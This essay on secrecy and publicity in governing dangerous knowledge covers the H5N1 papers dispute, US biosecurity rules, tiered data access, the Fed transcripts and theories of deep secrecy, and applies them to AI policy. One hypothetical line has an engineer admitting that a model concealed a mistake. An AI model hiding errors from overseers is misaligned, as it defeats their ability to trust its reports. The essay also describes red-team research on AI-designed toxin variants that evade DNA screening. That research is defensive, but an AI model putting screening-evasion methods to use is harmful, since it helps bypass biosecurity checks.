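Outsiders had little way to judge who was right. Within about two weeks the board had published its vote count and both sides' reasons, much more than most closed meetings produce. But its report described the speakers only as public health officials, influenza experts, journal editors and security experts, and it did not record how each member voted. Part of the evidence behind the reversal was unpublished or classified. Naming the speakers would not have helped anyone make a virus, and it would have let other flu scientists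 check whether skeptics of publication had a fair hearing. The public learned of the dispute because reporters at *Science* obtained the letter.

### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The advice to redact made sense only if the missing details could still reach the people who needed them, such as flu laboratories in countries where H5N1 was infecting poultry and people. No channel for this existed in December 2011, and officials failed to create one before the board met again. All the members who voted, on both sides, agreed that the government badly needed one. Their report mentions complex questions, "many of them legal issues", but does not explain them.

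Export law was one source of difficulty. US export rules cover goods and technical information, including information about certain dangerous pathogens. They exempt information that is already public and basic research that its authors intend to publish. Once editors cut the methods from a paper to keep them secret, those exemptions no longer clearly cover the methods. Emailing them to a laboratory in Indonesia or showing them to a foreign scientist in Wisconsin might then require a government license. Europe has export rules too, and the Dutch government required Fouchier to get a license before he sent the revised paper to *Science*.

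The Freedom of Information Act posed a separate problem. If a federal agency had kept the full text, it could have refused requests for it only under one of the Act's nine exemptions, and unclassified university research does not fit neatly into any of them. Someone would also have had to decide which scientists in which countries had a legitimate need to see the text, and what to do if one of them passed the details on.

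Without a workable way to share the details selectively, the board in effect had to choose between giving them to everyone and giving them to almost nobody. That favored publication more than the merits alone would have, because redaction would have kept the details from health officials too. The majority expected findings "in the very near future" that should go only to selected researchers and officials, and it urged the government to build a secure way to share them.

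### Reviewing the research before anyone does it

The board saw the two manuscripts only after the experiments were over. In March 2012, Representative Jim Sensenbrenner asked the White House why the board had not considered the risks earlier, as CIDRAP's *Details of H5N1 study spark queries from congressman, experts* (2012) describes. The board agreed that review should begin before a paper is finished. Since then, US policy has mostly tried to identify risky research before it starts, which leaves fewer dangerous findings to keep secret.

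On March 29, 2012, the day the board's meeting opened, the government published its first policy on dual-use research of concern. It required agencies to review the life sciences research they funded for certain kinds of experiments with 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy added duties for universities, and 2017 guidance covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. In 2024 the government merged these into one policy. Under it, researchers were to assess whether their projects fell into either of two risk categories, and their institutions had to set up review committees.

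The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that makes a pathogen more harmful) and ordered a new policy within 120 days. The new policy took more than fourteen months. Meanwhile, agencies halted 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

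The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that would have any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts, if the result could seriously harm society. It also bans recreating extinct pathogens. Work like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's would probably lose its funding under this policy, as would a reconstruction of the 1918 virus.

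Every applicant for federal life sciences funding must state in writing whether the project might produce a banned outcome. Researchers whose projects carry this risk must submit a plan to a single government-wide review body, which normally has 90 days to make its recommendation. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the applicants who answer no, so it does not have to rely entirely on scientists' accounts of their own work.

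The policy seems to reflect part of Osterholm's point. The review body must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out anything that would endanger security or reveal confidential business information. The policy counts information hazards among the harms that research can do, and an agency can require grant recipients to limit what they release. The policy leaves the decision to publish with the journals, whose editors "could consider" a stricter review for risky papers.

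Scientists gave the policy mixed reviews. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for tighter control of dangerous experiments, told 虎嗅网's source that the wording was so uncertain that the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it would discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal, the American Society for Microbiology's strategy chief, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer laboratories rather than prohibit work that helps detect and treat disease.

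In late 2026, much of this had not yet been implemented. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance, until November 17, and another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. As of November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, showed no such guidance from NIH. Projects that NIH had already identified as possibly dangerous remained on hold.

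The funding ban does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a country or institution the government has listed as a concern. A scientist can therefore use federal money to design a new pathogen on a computer, but needs the review body's recommendation before making it. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor how AI and biology combine. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this approach with a ban.

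### Giving some people the details

The most developed answer to the problem the board could not solve in 2012 came from a private project. Companies that make DNA to order screen each order for the genes of toxins and dangerous viruses, using software that compares it with known sequences. AI tools for designing proteins can rewrite a toxin's sequence so that it no longer resembles known ones, though the protein may still work. A team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft generated thousands of these variants by computer, tested whether screening tools detected them, and worked with four DNA companies on patches. *Science* published the results in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, whose abstract appears in Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project*.

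People who write screening software need the variants to test their products, but a smuggler could use them to choose an order that would get through. The paper therefore gives its methods and findings only in outline, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organization in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are and how they plan to use the files, and those it approves sign an agreement before receiving them. The arrangement allows IBBIS to release files once they are no longer dangerous, and provides for another organization to take over if IBBIS closes.

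This scheme avoided several of the obstacles of 2012. FOIA does not cover the files of IBBIS, a Swiss nonprofit, though export law still applies to any controlled information in them. The researchers proposed the restriction themselves, so no official had to impose one on a scientist who wanted to publish, and they had settled who would hold the data before the paper came out. IBBIS is less of an outsider than "third party" suggests, because Tessa Alexanian, one of the paper's authors, works there, as the contributor list in Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* shows. Figures on how many people apply, how many IBBIS turns away and how long they wait would help show whether the model works for scientists without well-known employers.

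Another way to guard a dangerous list is to let people use it without reading it. SecureDNA, a screening project that began at the MIT Media Lab, encrypts both the customer's order and its database of dangerous sequences, then compares them while they are still encrypted. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the DNA company learns whether an order matches but cannot search the database for ideas. Such tools will matter more from July 2027, when federally funded scientists will have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that meet a new national screening policy.

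Other researchers want to restrict some data before anyone trains an AI model on it. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, proposed sorting biological data into five security levels, somewhat like the biosafety levels for laboratories. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of governing certain biological data as hospitals govern health records. Nearly all data would stay open, with controls only on the narrow band that would materially help someone cause harm. The researchers want the controls in place early because data that reaches the open web "can't be recalled", as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) put it.

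*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes applying tiers to the AI tools instead, so that developers would give the most capable design software only to users they had checked. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) takes an industry perspective. American biological data is scattered across systems that do not work together, and Judd hopes one framework for managed access could make the data both safer and easier for legitimate users to find.

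*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) doubts that academic laboratories, which often lack security staff, will adopt schemes like these. Outbreaks are a harder problem because scientists around the world need data on a new virus within days, which may be exactly when the data is most dangerous. A system that takes weeks to approve a request would fail in an outbreak, so any such scheme needs a fast exception written in advance. None of these proposals had the force of law in the United States by late 2026.

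### Where the comparison with AI holds

In 2011 the board first wanted to announce that something was possible and hold back the instructions, an approach that applies fairly well to AI. A developer can disclose that its model can break into power networks without explaining how. Vetted access applies too. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders resembles how IBBIS controls access to the protein data, except that Anthropic picked the recipients itself.

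The two fields differ first in who owns the research. Fouchier and Kawaoka were scientists on public grants who wanted to publish, and the government was asking them to hold back. An AI company usually wants to keep its training methods and many of its test results private, so a legislature has to ask it to disclose more. The government also has less leverage over AI companies. US officials control biology research mainly by attaching conditions to grants, and those conditions don't bind privately funded work. The 2026 policy only "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures, and its drafters acknowledged that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation. Companies pay for most frontier AI development themselves, so Congress could not copy the biosecurity rules just by changing grant terms.

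Dangerous facts also tend to stay dangerous longer in biology than in AI. The recipe for a virus that could infect people in 2011 would probably still work today, which is a reason to keep it secret indefinitely. Most facts about AI go out of date sooner, as the arrival of GLM-5.3 five months after Mythos Preview suggests. Expert judgments also go out of date quickly. In April 2025 the US National Academy of Sciences stated that AI tools could not design a self-replicating organism such as a virus. *ADAPT*, a proposal for detecting AI-designed pathogens, points out that researchers published the first working AI-generated genomes that September, for a virus that infects bacteria. An official assurance that a danger does not exist therefore needs a review date as much as a secret does.

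Finally, biosecurity had an expert body independent of the laboratories whose work it judged. The NSABB could question researchers, see classified material and publish a dissent, although the agency that funded the research also ran the board. AI has government testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, but they examine models rather than convene outside scientists for a recorded vote on whether a company should publish a particular finding. Osterholm complained that officials had chosen one-sided speakers to brief the NSABB, a board of specialists. This problem may be worse when a developer briefs congressional staff about its own model, because the developer is often the only speaker and few of the listeners are specialists.

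## The case for private talks: people may reason better unobserved

The bird flu dispute was about dangerous facts, but another argument for confidentiality applies even when publishing a discussion would help nobody do harm. According to this candour argument, people reason and compromise better when nobody is watching. In private, a legislator might admit to not understanding how an AI company tests its models, or give up a favorite clause in a bill, but do neither on camera. This claim about behavior can be tested, and some of the best evidence comes from a committee that sets interest rates.

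### A closed convention and an open assembly

The delegates who wrote the US Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787 met behind closed doors and agreed not to repeat what anyone said there. Two years later, the assembly that wrote France's first constitution began its debates in front of crowded galleries. The social theorist Jon Elster compared the two assemblies, distinguishing arguing, in which speakers try to persuade each other with reasons, from bargaining, in which they use threats and promises.

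Elster thought that the Philadelphia delegates argued better than the French deputies. James Madison, who was at Philadelphia, later explained that a delegate who had taken a position in public would have felt obliged to defend it, but in private he could change his mind. The French deputies often played to the galleries and tried to outdo each other in zeal. Those who opposed popular measures had reason to fear the crowd, because lists of how they had voted circulated in Paris.

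But secrecy also made bargaining easier. Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the Philadelphia convention that if the large states broke up the union, the small ones would find a foreign ally, a threat he could hardly have made in public. Public speakers have to present selfish demands as serving the common good, which makes it hard to press for things that plainly contradict it. Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins its review of the case for public deliberation with this argument.

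Some of the private bargains were ugly. New England delegates agreed that Congress could not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and in return southern delegates dropped their demand for a two-thirds majority on shipping laws. The enslaved people harmed by this compromise had no representatives at the convention.

Two assemblies are too few to show that secrecy caused the difference in quality. They also worked under different conditions. Philadelphia had 55 delegates, while France had about 1,200 deputies working in the middle of a revolution. Historians have not always helped settle the question. In Democracy Paradox's *Does Democracy Die in Darkness* (2023), an interview with the historian Katlyn Carter, the host remarks that many books mention the convention's closed doors only in passing.

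### Why a watched negotiator takes a hard line

The political scientist David Stasavage used a formal model to explain why negotiators posture in front of an audience. In the model, voters don't know whether their representative shares their interests, so they judge by what they can see.

Suppose voters think that half of all representatives are loyal to them and half are too friendly to AI companies. A loyal representative negotiating an AI bill learns, 40 percent of the time, that a compromise with the industry is the best deal available. A disloyal one always wants the compromise. If everyone speaks sincerely in public, a voter who hears a representative support the compromise should put the chance that she is loyal at only 29 percent (0.2 divided by 0.7). A representative who rejects it must be loyal. So a loyal representative who wants to be reelected has reason to reject a compromise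 she believes in. Disloyal representatives have the same incentive, and once they all reject the compromise, voters learn nothing from their speeches.

In a closed negotiation, voters see only the final deal, which several people made together, so nobody gains much by posturing. But a disloyal representative can also push for a bad deal without voters noticing. Privacy therefore makes more sense the more reason voters have to trust their representatives.

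The political theorist Simone Chambers described how private and public settings can each weaken a debate. In private, people may stop giving reasons that the public could accept and appeal to the narrow interests of those present. A representative might say, "I can't support the energy reporting rule, because a company is building a data center in my district." In public, people may be less frank, and the same representative might say that the rule threatens American innovation. Chambers called this plebiscitory reason, meaning speech that flatters an audience and protects the speaker's image. The private remark is more honest, and a colleague could respond by offering the data center more time to comply, but it gives other citizens no reason to accept the result.

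Political theorists disagree about whether secrecy or publicity does more harm to deliberation. A chapter of *Secret Government* (2021) argues that legislators should deliberate in private, but only with outside checks and carefully chosen participants. Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, uses Belgium's state reform of 2010 and 2011 to defend openness, while granting that openness can encourage crowd-pleasing and conformity.

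### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The US Federal Reserve's Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets interest rates. Its 19 members are the Fed's seven governors and the presidents of its 12 regional banks. Staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from a House committee, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay.

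Greenspan told the House that members could not test half-formed ideas if they expected to see them in print, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could check his prediction because they had word-for-word records of the committee's meetings from before and after its members knew the public would read them.

Formal votes understated how often committee members disagreed. In *The FOMC*, the economist Ellen Meade used meeting transcripts to show that members disagreed with Greenspan's proposals about 30 percent of the time in discussion but dissented in only 7.5 percent of votes. She examined about 1,200 statements of preference from 72 meetings between 1989 and 1997, recording whether each member agreed with Greenspan or wanted a higher or lower rate.

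Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to compare the two periods. They found that members were less likely to disagree with Greenspan aloud after 1993, even after controlling for economic conditions and the Fed's forecasts. As a check, they ran the same test on formal votes, which the Fed had always published, and found no change. They suggested that openness may have let Greenspan's views dominate interest rate policy.

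In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) estimated the size of the drop using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. In their before-and-after comparison, governors disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time under secrecy and about 10 percentage points less often after it ended. Regional presidents' disagreement fell by about 4 points.

This kind of comparison can mislead because other things also changed in the 1990s. President Clinton appointed more academic economists as governors, and the economy moved from recession to growth.

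### Better preparation, fewer questions

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) deals with this problem by comparing people who sat in the same meetings. New members have reputations to make, so publicity should affect them more than it affects people who have spent decades at the Fed. Economic theory predicts that publicity could make new members prepare harder (a discipline effect) and also make them afraid to stand out (a conformity effect).

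The study followed the 19 people who were on the committee in October 1993, covering meetings from 1989 to 1997. It used software that sorts words into 40 topics to measure what each member talked about. It also analyzed two parts of the meeting separately. Members arrived with prepared remarks on the state of the economy, but they had to improvise more when discussing the interest rate, because Greenspan spoke first and they responded to his proposal.

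The table shows how much more a newcomer changed after 1993 than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| | Remarks on the economy (prepared) | Discussion of the rate (more improvised) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Range of topics | Wider | Narrower |
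| Estimated chance of not disagreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | Up 3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, since they brought more data and raised subjects that their colleagues had not. In the improvised discussion, they asked far fewer questions and stayed closer to the group. Almost none of these differences appeared in a test that used October 1990 as a false date for the change, which suggests that the newcomers were not already changing in these ways.

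Hansen and colleagues then asked which effect was stronger. They scored each member on how well that member's topics predicted what the others would talk about later, using a method similar to Google's for ranking web pages. Newcomers scored higher after 1993, particularly for their influence on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the discipline effect was at least as strong as the conformity effect, but they did not claim that interest rate decisions improved. Greenspan may also have picked up a newcomer's topic without learning anything from it.

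The finding on disagreement is weaker than the finding on questions. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade's record of who disagreed. The fall in the number of questions doesn't depend on the topic software.

Iaryczower and colleagues agreed that openness reduced disagreement, but they estimated that it made members more likely overall to recommend the right policy. Members gave better advice in recessions and worse advice in booms. The main reason was that governors and presidents who usually favored low or high rates played down that leaning to look competent and unbiased. Members may therefore give better advice even when they are conforming. The estimate depends heavily on the researchers' model, however, because they could not directly observe which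 recommendation was correct and had to infer it from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations.

Their results also contain something like the posturing that Stasavage described. Regional presidents often wanted higher rates than the chair did. Once they knew the public would read the transcripts, those whose districts had high unemployment largely stopped objecting. In their model, a typical president's chance of disagreeing was 29 percent when local unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and about zero when it was a little over 3 points above. They found no such consistent link under secrecy. Members of Congress answer to their districts much more directly than bank presidents do, so an audience may affect them more.

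### Moving the conversation elsewhere

Publishing a meeting's transcript can also push the real discussion out of the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, modeled a three-person committee whose members want to look like able decision-makers. Able people in the model tend to agree, so disagreement makes members look less able. If the transcript is public, they settle their differences beforehand and present a united front. Publication achieves nothing if everyone attends this pre-meeting. If only some attend, they may settle the matter without hearing the others, and the decision can be worse than one from a fully closed meeting.

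The same model gives some reason to distrust closed meetings. Outsiders who see only a bold decision may take it as a sign that every member agreed, so a committee that cares about its reputation may act boldly on weak evidence.

Some evidence suggests that the Fed's debate moved outside its meetings. Calomiris (2020) thinks that members negotiate embarrassing disagreements there, and notes that governors formally dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, but only four of those dissents came after 1993. The governors all work in Washington, and Greenspan used to visit each of them before a meeting to explain his views. But the Fed already published votes before 1993, so the transcripts alone don't obviously explain the drop. Hansen and colleagues doubt that private talks account for their results, which grew stronger when they left the governors out.

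If Congress opened a closed committee session on AI to the public, some of the discussion might move to visits to members' offices, which leave no transcript and reach fewer legislators.

### What lobbyists write in private

Federal Reserve officials are experts who share a broad goal, and bank lobbyists don't take part in their meetings. A company's representative, by contrast, has a client to serve. Naurin (2007) explains in *Backstage behaviour* that negotiation theory and theories of public deliberation give opposite advice on whether such people should talk in private. Negotiation theorists warn that an audience makes it harder to solve problems and can drive the sides further apart, but theorists of public deliberation expect it to make people argue from the public interest.

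If publicity makes people argue less selfishly, lobbyists' private letters should be more openly selfish than their public statements. Naurin, in *Deliberation behind closed doors*, tested this with business lobbyists, the people he thought most likely to behave selfishly. He collected formerly confidential lobbying letters and interviewed lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm, asking how they would act in more and less public hypothetical situations. He found that theorists had overrated the good influence of publicity. Even behind closed doors, the lobbyists had to adapt to what officials expected to hear.

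Lobbyists have to offer public reasons even in private, which is reassuring. An AI company that wants Congress to override state laws will probably write about consistent safety standards whether or not it expects its letter to be published. But if its private letter resembles a public one, confidentiality has done little to make the company franker with officials about what it stands to gain. It has mainly kept rivals and critics from checking whether the public reasons are true.

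Naurin's evidence comes from Sweden and the European Union before 2007. It may not apply to Washington, where companies give money to campaigns, or to AI, where a company often knows far more about its product than officials do.

### When the company is in the room

Company representatives often attend private talks on AI policy, as they did at Senator Chuck Schumer's closed AI forums. A legislator in such a meeting is watched by a company she may regulate, so the candour argument is wrong to assume that nobody is watching. She may be slow to call the company's safety tests weak if she needs its engineers to explain the next model. The company, unlike voters, also learns which members are wavering.

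The argument is stronger when committee members negotiate with each other. Two representatives from different parties could explore a trade, such as a federal testing requirement in exchange for limits on state laws, before either has to defend it at home. Privacy also helps aides who need to ask basic questions. The fall in newcomers' questions at the Fed suggests that inexperienced people are quickest to go quiet once others can read what they said, and most members of Congress are newcomers to AI.

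Company employees can also be franker in private. An engineer might tell a committee's staff that nobody at the company understands why a model concealed a mistake, an admission the company's lawyers would probably cut from public testimony. Such candor is a better reason for privacy than a company's wish to lobby unobserved.

Hansen and colleagues cite the Bank of England as an example of how to keep the benefits of publicity while limiting its costs. Members of its rate-setting committee talk freely on one day and read prepared statements on the next, and the Bank publishes a transcript of only the second day, after eight years. Members of a congressional committee could likewise think aloud in private and then have to explain their votes in public. The Fed evidence suggests that companies should testify in public, because they prepare their testimony in advance and publicity improved prepared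 remarks at the Fed.

### A frank discussion on a livestream

Legislators don't always need privacy to speak frankly. On April 16, 2026, two House Oversight subcommittees held a roundtable on AI that the public could attend or watch by livestream, according to an announcement from Rep. Eric Burlison's office, *Burlison and Timmons Announce Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence Influencing American Prosperity* (2026). The headline of SecurityWeek's story about it, *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI*, makes the meeting sound private.

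Members of both parties spoke bluntly anyway. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost of Florida, the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits on AI. Another Democrat, Dave Min of California, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on people's lives.

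The roundtable is evidence that legislators can be frank in public, but it is a small example. A politician risks little by saying that AI is frightening, and criticizing Congress may even win votes. Nobody had to give up a position or agree to the text of a bill. The announced speakers came from a think tank, a university, a manufacturers' association, an advocacy group, John Deere and a manufacturing technology company, so members could voice worries about Anthropic's Mythos model with nobody from Anthropic on the list.

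## The case for publicity: rules must be open to those they bind

People who want to hide dangerous facts, or to talk in private, usually accept that a legislature should normally be open and ask for an exception. Defenders of publicity explain why openness should be normal and what anyone who wants an exception owes the public. Most of them accept some secrets, but want officials to admit to keeping them and to give reasons. They object most strongly to hiding the rules that people have to follow.

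### Bentham's open assembly

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham devoted a chapter to publicity in a 1791 essay on legislative procedure, included in *Works of Jeremy Bentham* and written partly for the new French assembly, which had crowded galleries. Bentham thought that power constantly tempts legislators to serve themselves, and that a watching public gives them the most reliable reason to resist. He argued that open debates also let voters judge representatives by what they have done, let outsiders send in facts that the assembly lacks, and entertain the public. People would also trust a law more readily if they had heard its makers answer the objections to it.

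Some critics thought the public too ignorant to judge its rulers. Bentham replied that people judge them anyway, and do it worse without the evidence. *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017), a study of his political theory, argues that, for Bentham, trust and distrust go together. Citizens who can check on their representatives have some grounds for trusting them.

Bentham allowed secrecy when publicity would help an enemy, hurt innocent people unnecessarily, or punish guilty people too severely. The first exception covers an unpatched flaw in a power company's software. None of the exceptions covers a legislator's wish to speak frankly or a company's wish to hide its requests from critics. Bentham called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and said it should not be the normal system of government. In *The Principles of International Law* he rejected secrecy even for Britain's foreign department,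 where an exception for enemies might seem most useful.

He did not want everyone to live in public, however. He favored secret ballots so that landlords and employers could not punish people for their votes. He also planned a home that would shelter unmarried pregnant women from view, which Collins (2021) discusses in *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth*. Both proposals protect people with little power from those with more. By the same reasoning, an engineer who warns a committee about an AI company has a better claim to anonymity than the company.

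### Kant's test

In 1795 the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a test for policies that affect other people's rights. Under this test, a policy is unjust if it could succeed only in secret because announcing it would turn everyone against it. One of his examples is a state that makes promises to its allies but intends to break them whenever its own survival seems to require it. If the state declared this intention, others would refuse to ally with it.

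The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Kant's test as hypothetical publicity, since it concerns what would happen if a policy became known and does not require anyone to publish it. The entry contrasts Kant with Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian who thought an act could be right if done secretly even when it would be wrong to recommend it openly. Kant warned that passing the test does not make a policy just, because a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything.

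The result also depends on how generally one describes the policy. If police announce that they will search a particular warehouse on Tuesday, they will find it empty, but that doesn't make the search unjust. They can safely announce a general policy of searching without warning when a judge approves. The test therefore works best on general policies. "We tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details after a deadline" passes, and Google's Project Zero announces such a policy. "We let one developer help write the test that its own model must pass, and we don't mention it" would probably fail, because the developer's rivals would object as soon as they heard about it.

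### Publicity about secrecy

The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson made publicity a principle of deliberative democracy, the view that people who make binding decisions owe reasons to the people they bind. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996) they argued that those reasons must be public, because citizens can't accept or correct a reason they never hear. They allowed for secrets, but noted that citizens can challenge a secret only if they know officials are keeping it. A secret whose existence is hidden leaves them "entirely at the mercy of the secret-keepers".

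Thompson's *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) developed this into a general answer to a dilemma. Citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they don't know about, but some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details. For example, a city may want its police to use unmarked cars, but publishing the license plates would let people identify them.

Officials can soften the conflict by releasing the details later or by describing the policy in general terms now. Neither is enough alone, because details that come out years later can't prevent a harm, and an official who writes the general description can leave out whatever is embarrassing. Thompson concluded that the decision to keep something secret must itself be public, so that citizens or their representatives can debate whether it is justified and change it. Thompson called this "second-order publicity". For example,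 the city's residents can vote on whether to allow unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked.

In *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser (2007) argues that if Congress sets the rules on secrecy through an open process, they should override a president's claim of executive privilege, the asserted right to withhold information from the other branches. Otherwise, officials could ignore rules that the public had been free to debate.

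### Shallow and deep secrets

A shallow secret is one the public knows is being kept, and a deep secret is one the public doesn't know exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele introduced the terms in 1988 to analyze private disputes. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work but not what the boss said, the discussion is a shallow secret. It is a deep secret if she doesn't know the meeting took place.

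The legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, argued that government secrets rarely fit either description perfectly, because many officials and citizens know different amounts about them. He placed secrets on a scale by asking four things, which he illustrated with an imaginary plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to kill a foreign prime minister:

- **How many people know that something is hidden?** Each additional person is another chance for someone to object, or for outsiders to piece the plot together.
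- **What sorts of people know?** Intelligence officers share training and habits of secrecy. A few Justice Department lawyers would look at the plot differently, because assassination is illegal and their job is to enforce the law.
- **How much do they know?** People who know the outline of a secret and how to ask about it are better placed than people with a vague suspicion.
- **When do they know?** If the public hears of the plot just after the killing, it has learned too late to influence the decision.

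By these measures, some confidential meetings in Congress are deeper secrets than others. A closed hearing that follows a recorded vote is a fairly shallow secret, because anyone can look up the subject and members of both parties hear the witnesses. An AI company's visit to one legislator's office without any public notice may be a deep secret. Pozen expected deep secrets to be rarer in Congress than in the executive branch, partly because each party gains by exposing the other, but that check doesn't work if only one party knows about the meeting.

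Deep secrets do particular harm because outsiders don't know they have anything to contribute. An engineer who knows that a proposed repair will fail cannot warn a committee that nobody knows is considering it. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that it is also hard to file a Freedom of Information Act request for records without knowing they exist. Pozen adds that deep secrecy can cause leaks. Officials who object to a deep secret have few people they can complain to without revealing it. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, exposed a secret surveillance program by calling the *New York Times*.

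Private talks can bring their benefits without deep secrecy, in which outsiders do not know that the talks exist. The justices of the US Supreme Court seem able to deliberate even though everyone knows they discuss cases in private. The candour argument therefore justifies hiding what people said in a meeting but not the fact that they met. Pozen grants that naming the participants may bring press speculation and political pressure, but they can still speak freely if they trust that their words will stay private.

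The harder cases are secrets that even a general announcement would spoil. Thompson acknowledged such secrets but gave no examples, so Pozen supplied two. One is the CIA's plot, since any hint would put the target on guard. In the other, health officials find a new virus in one part of the country and say nothing while they learn how it spreads, because an early warning might cause panic. Pozen's main objection to both is that the people keeping the secret also decide what counts as a good outcome. In the virus case, some citizens might accept a risk of panic in return for a chance to protect themselves.

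AI could produce a similar case. Suppose government testers discover that a model has a dangerous ability that nobody else suspects. If they announce that they are keeping a secret about the model, rivals and attackers will start looking for it. The testers could instead publish a policy in advance that lets them conceal a newly found ability for up to four weeks while they warn the people who can defend against it. They would have to tell a bipartisan committee immediately and the public at the end. Until then, the public would not know that this particular secret existed, but would know that such secrets were possible.

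A general policy of this kind gives the public less notice than it seems to. During the Second World War, Americans knew that the military kept its weapons research secret, but few would have guessed that this research included radiation experiments on people. Pozen infers that this is why Gutmann and Thompson called the experiments deep secrets. A policy that allows officials to keep "security-relevant findings" secret could likewise cover things that nobody who approved it had in mind.

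### Facts, discussions and rules

One government file on an AI model might describe a flaw in a utility's software, include notes from officials' debate over how serious it is, and set out the standard that models must meet before the government buys them. Officials may call all of this sensitive testing information, but the arguments for secrecy apply very differently to a fact, a discussion and a rule.

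| | Dangerous fact (the flaw) | Discussion (the argument) | Rule (the standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Bentham's exceptions cover it? | Yes, because it would help an enemy | Only where it reveals such a fact or would hurt someone unfairly | Rarely |
| What can officials announce without spoiling the secret? | How many flaws they are withholding, and until when | Who met, when and about what | The whole text |
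| When should secrecy end? | When a fix is out or the deadline passes | Possibly years later, if the decision and its reasons are public | Before the rule takes effect |
| Who needs all of it? | People who can repair the flaw | The participants, and later historians | Everyone it binds or affects |

Facts and discussions can be shallow secrets and still be useful, but a rule guides people only if they know what it requires. In *Truth versus Ashhurst* (1792), Bentham argued that English judges made law for people the way a man trains a dog, by waiting until it does something he dislikes and then beating it. A company is in much the same position if it learns of a safety standard only when its model fails to meet it.

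Announcing that a secret rule exists does not solve this problem. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, an essay that revisits Thompson's defense of secrecy, starts from the idea that political authority does not depend on the content of each decision. People may have a duty to obey a tax law they think unwise because a legitimate government passed it. That idea may help to justify a secret military operation, which requires nothing of most citizens, but it helps much less with a secret rule, because people cannot obey an instruction they haven't seen.

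The usual reasons for secrecy are also weaker for rules. Publishing a rule that a model must not help an amateur break into a power network gives an attacker no method. Confidentiality lets officials speak candidly while they are making up their minds, but they have already decided by the time a rule takes effect. Woods (2018), in *The Transparency Tax*, finds that lawmakers can be fully open about what a law requires with few drawbacks. Openness about everyone's motives has more drawbacks, because people who agree on a rule often support it for different reasons.

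American law already makes part of this distinction between rules and the deliberation behind them. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to publish their general rules, and an agency usually cannot penalize someone under an unpublished rule that the person had no notice of. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exemption for internal deliberations did not cover memos explaining why a labor agency's top lawyer had decided not to bring a case, because those memos recorded final decisions and worked as law inside the agency. Memos written before a decision could stay private.

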